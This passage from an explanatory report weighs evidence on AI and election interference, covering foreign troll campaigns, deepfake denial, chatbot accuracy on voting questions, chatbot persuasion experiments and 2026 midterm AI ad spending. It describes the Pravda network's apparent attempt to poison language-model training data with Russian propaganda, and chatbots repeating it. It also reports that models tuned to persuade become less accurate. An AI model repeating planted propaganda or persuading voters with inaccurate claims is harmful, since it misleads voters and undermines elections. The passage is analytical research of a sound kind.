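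The evidence on foreign campaigns in general is similar. Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from American Twitter users with the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency that had appeared in their feeds in 2016. One per cent of the users, most of them committed Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure. The researchers found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Foreign Affairs Committee in 2025 that there was "no strong empirical evidence" of such campaigns affecting results in large, fairly stable democracies. He still considered the campaigns a hostile act and a breach of fair play.

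Aspen Digital has interpreted the same year more cautiously, with good reason. A count of viral cases will miss a voice message sent to one neighbourhood, a rumour in a Spanish-language chat group, or a fake so convincing that nobody reported it. A study that finds no average effect among millions can't rule out an effect on a few thousand people, which might be enough to change the result of a vote in Moldova.

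This evidence most directly weakens Havlicek's claim of "enormous impacts", at least if she meant effects on votes. Her words were about "the dynamics of electoral discourse", which is vaguer and harder to test. The evidence does little to weaken her claim that AI has improved hostile states' capabilities, since an intelligence service can have better tools and still change few minds. It also doesn't count against the disruption she described, which doesn't depend on persuading voters. On election day in November 2024, bomb threats briefly closed polling places in several American states, and the FBI said that many appeared to come from Russian email domains. Simon and Altay also want more attention paid to attacks on election integrity and to voters losing access to the ballot, so she and the sceptics are closer on this point than their headlines suggest.

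### Trust, and chatbots as a source of news

Her claim about trust needs different evidence, because a fake can do damage by making people doubt what is real. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely said that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was AI-generated. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether this kind of denial helps politicians. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation regained some support when people had read about it in text. When there was video, the denial mostly failed, though people may come to trust video less as fakes improve.

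Roberta Braga of the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas told the committee that her institute had shown false claims and conspiracy theories to more than 3,000 Latinos in the United States. In March 2024, 62% rejected the claims or were unsure about them, and by September the figure was 66%. Braga took this as a sign of growing uncertainty, but the measure combines people who correctly reject a falsehood with people who can't decide, and it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The evidence doesn't yet establish Havlicek's claim that trust was falling "because of the existence of AI".

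The warnings about chatbots as a source of news come from ISD more than from Havlicek. In ISD (2026), published in September, Max Read and Valeria de la Fuente reported that leading chatbots often gave outdated, unclear or inaccurate answers about elections and voting procedures. In a separate test, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on various news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study's higher figure, a 90% failure rate, also counts bias and poor choice of sources.

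Foreign states may be trying to exploit this. Jankowicz described the Pravda network, several hundred pro-Russian websites that publish at least 3.6 million articles a year. She surmised that they are meant to get Russian propaganda into the text that language models learn from, and said that large commercial models had repeated it when her group asked about Ukraine. As for how many people might see such answers, ISD puts the share of Americans who get news from chatbots at about 10%, but says that 60% read AI-generated summaries of search results, presumably often without having chosen to consult an AI.

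Chatbots also weaken the sceptical case, which rests partly on how little ordinary political advertising achieves. Before recent national elections, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans, Canadians and Poles talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reports that the chatbot was about four times as persuasive as traditional campaign videos. In the American experiment, likely Trump voters moved about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. A companion study in *Science* found that the most persuasive models give people large numbers of facts and arguments, and that tuning a model to persuade makes it less accurate. However, the people in Lin's experiments had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and a campaign or foreign agency would first have to get undecided voters to do the same.

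### The 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. Nieman Lab (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, reported that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 total was small, which the figures imply was about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90% of the ads. Fortune (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, described uses ranging from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

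Campaigns paid the $187 million to show people these ads, but the spending isn't evidence that anyone watched to the end, believed what they saw, or voted differently. View counts are not much better, since one person may account for several views, and many viewers will already support the candidate or live in another state. To measure an ad's effect on votes, a researcher would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see it. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing the ad with the conventional one the campaign would otherwise have run. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled field experiments on conventional campaigning, and their best estimate of its persuasive effect in American general elections was zero.

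The spending figures also have little bearing on Havlicek's warnings about Russia, China and Iran, since they cover American groups advertising to American voters. The missing labels are more relevant to what she said about trust, because a viewer who learns that most AI-made political videos are unlabelled has a reason to doubt real ones too.
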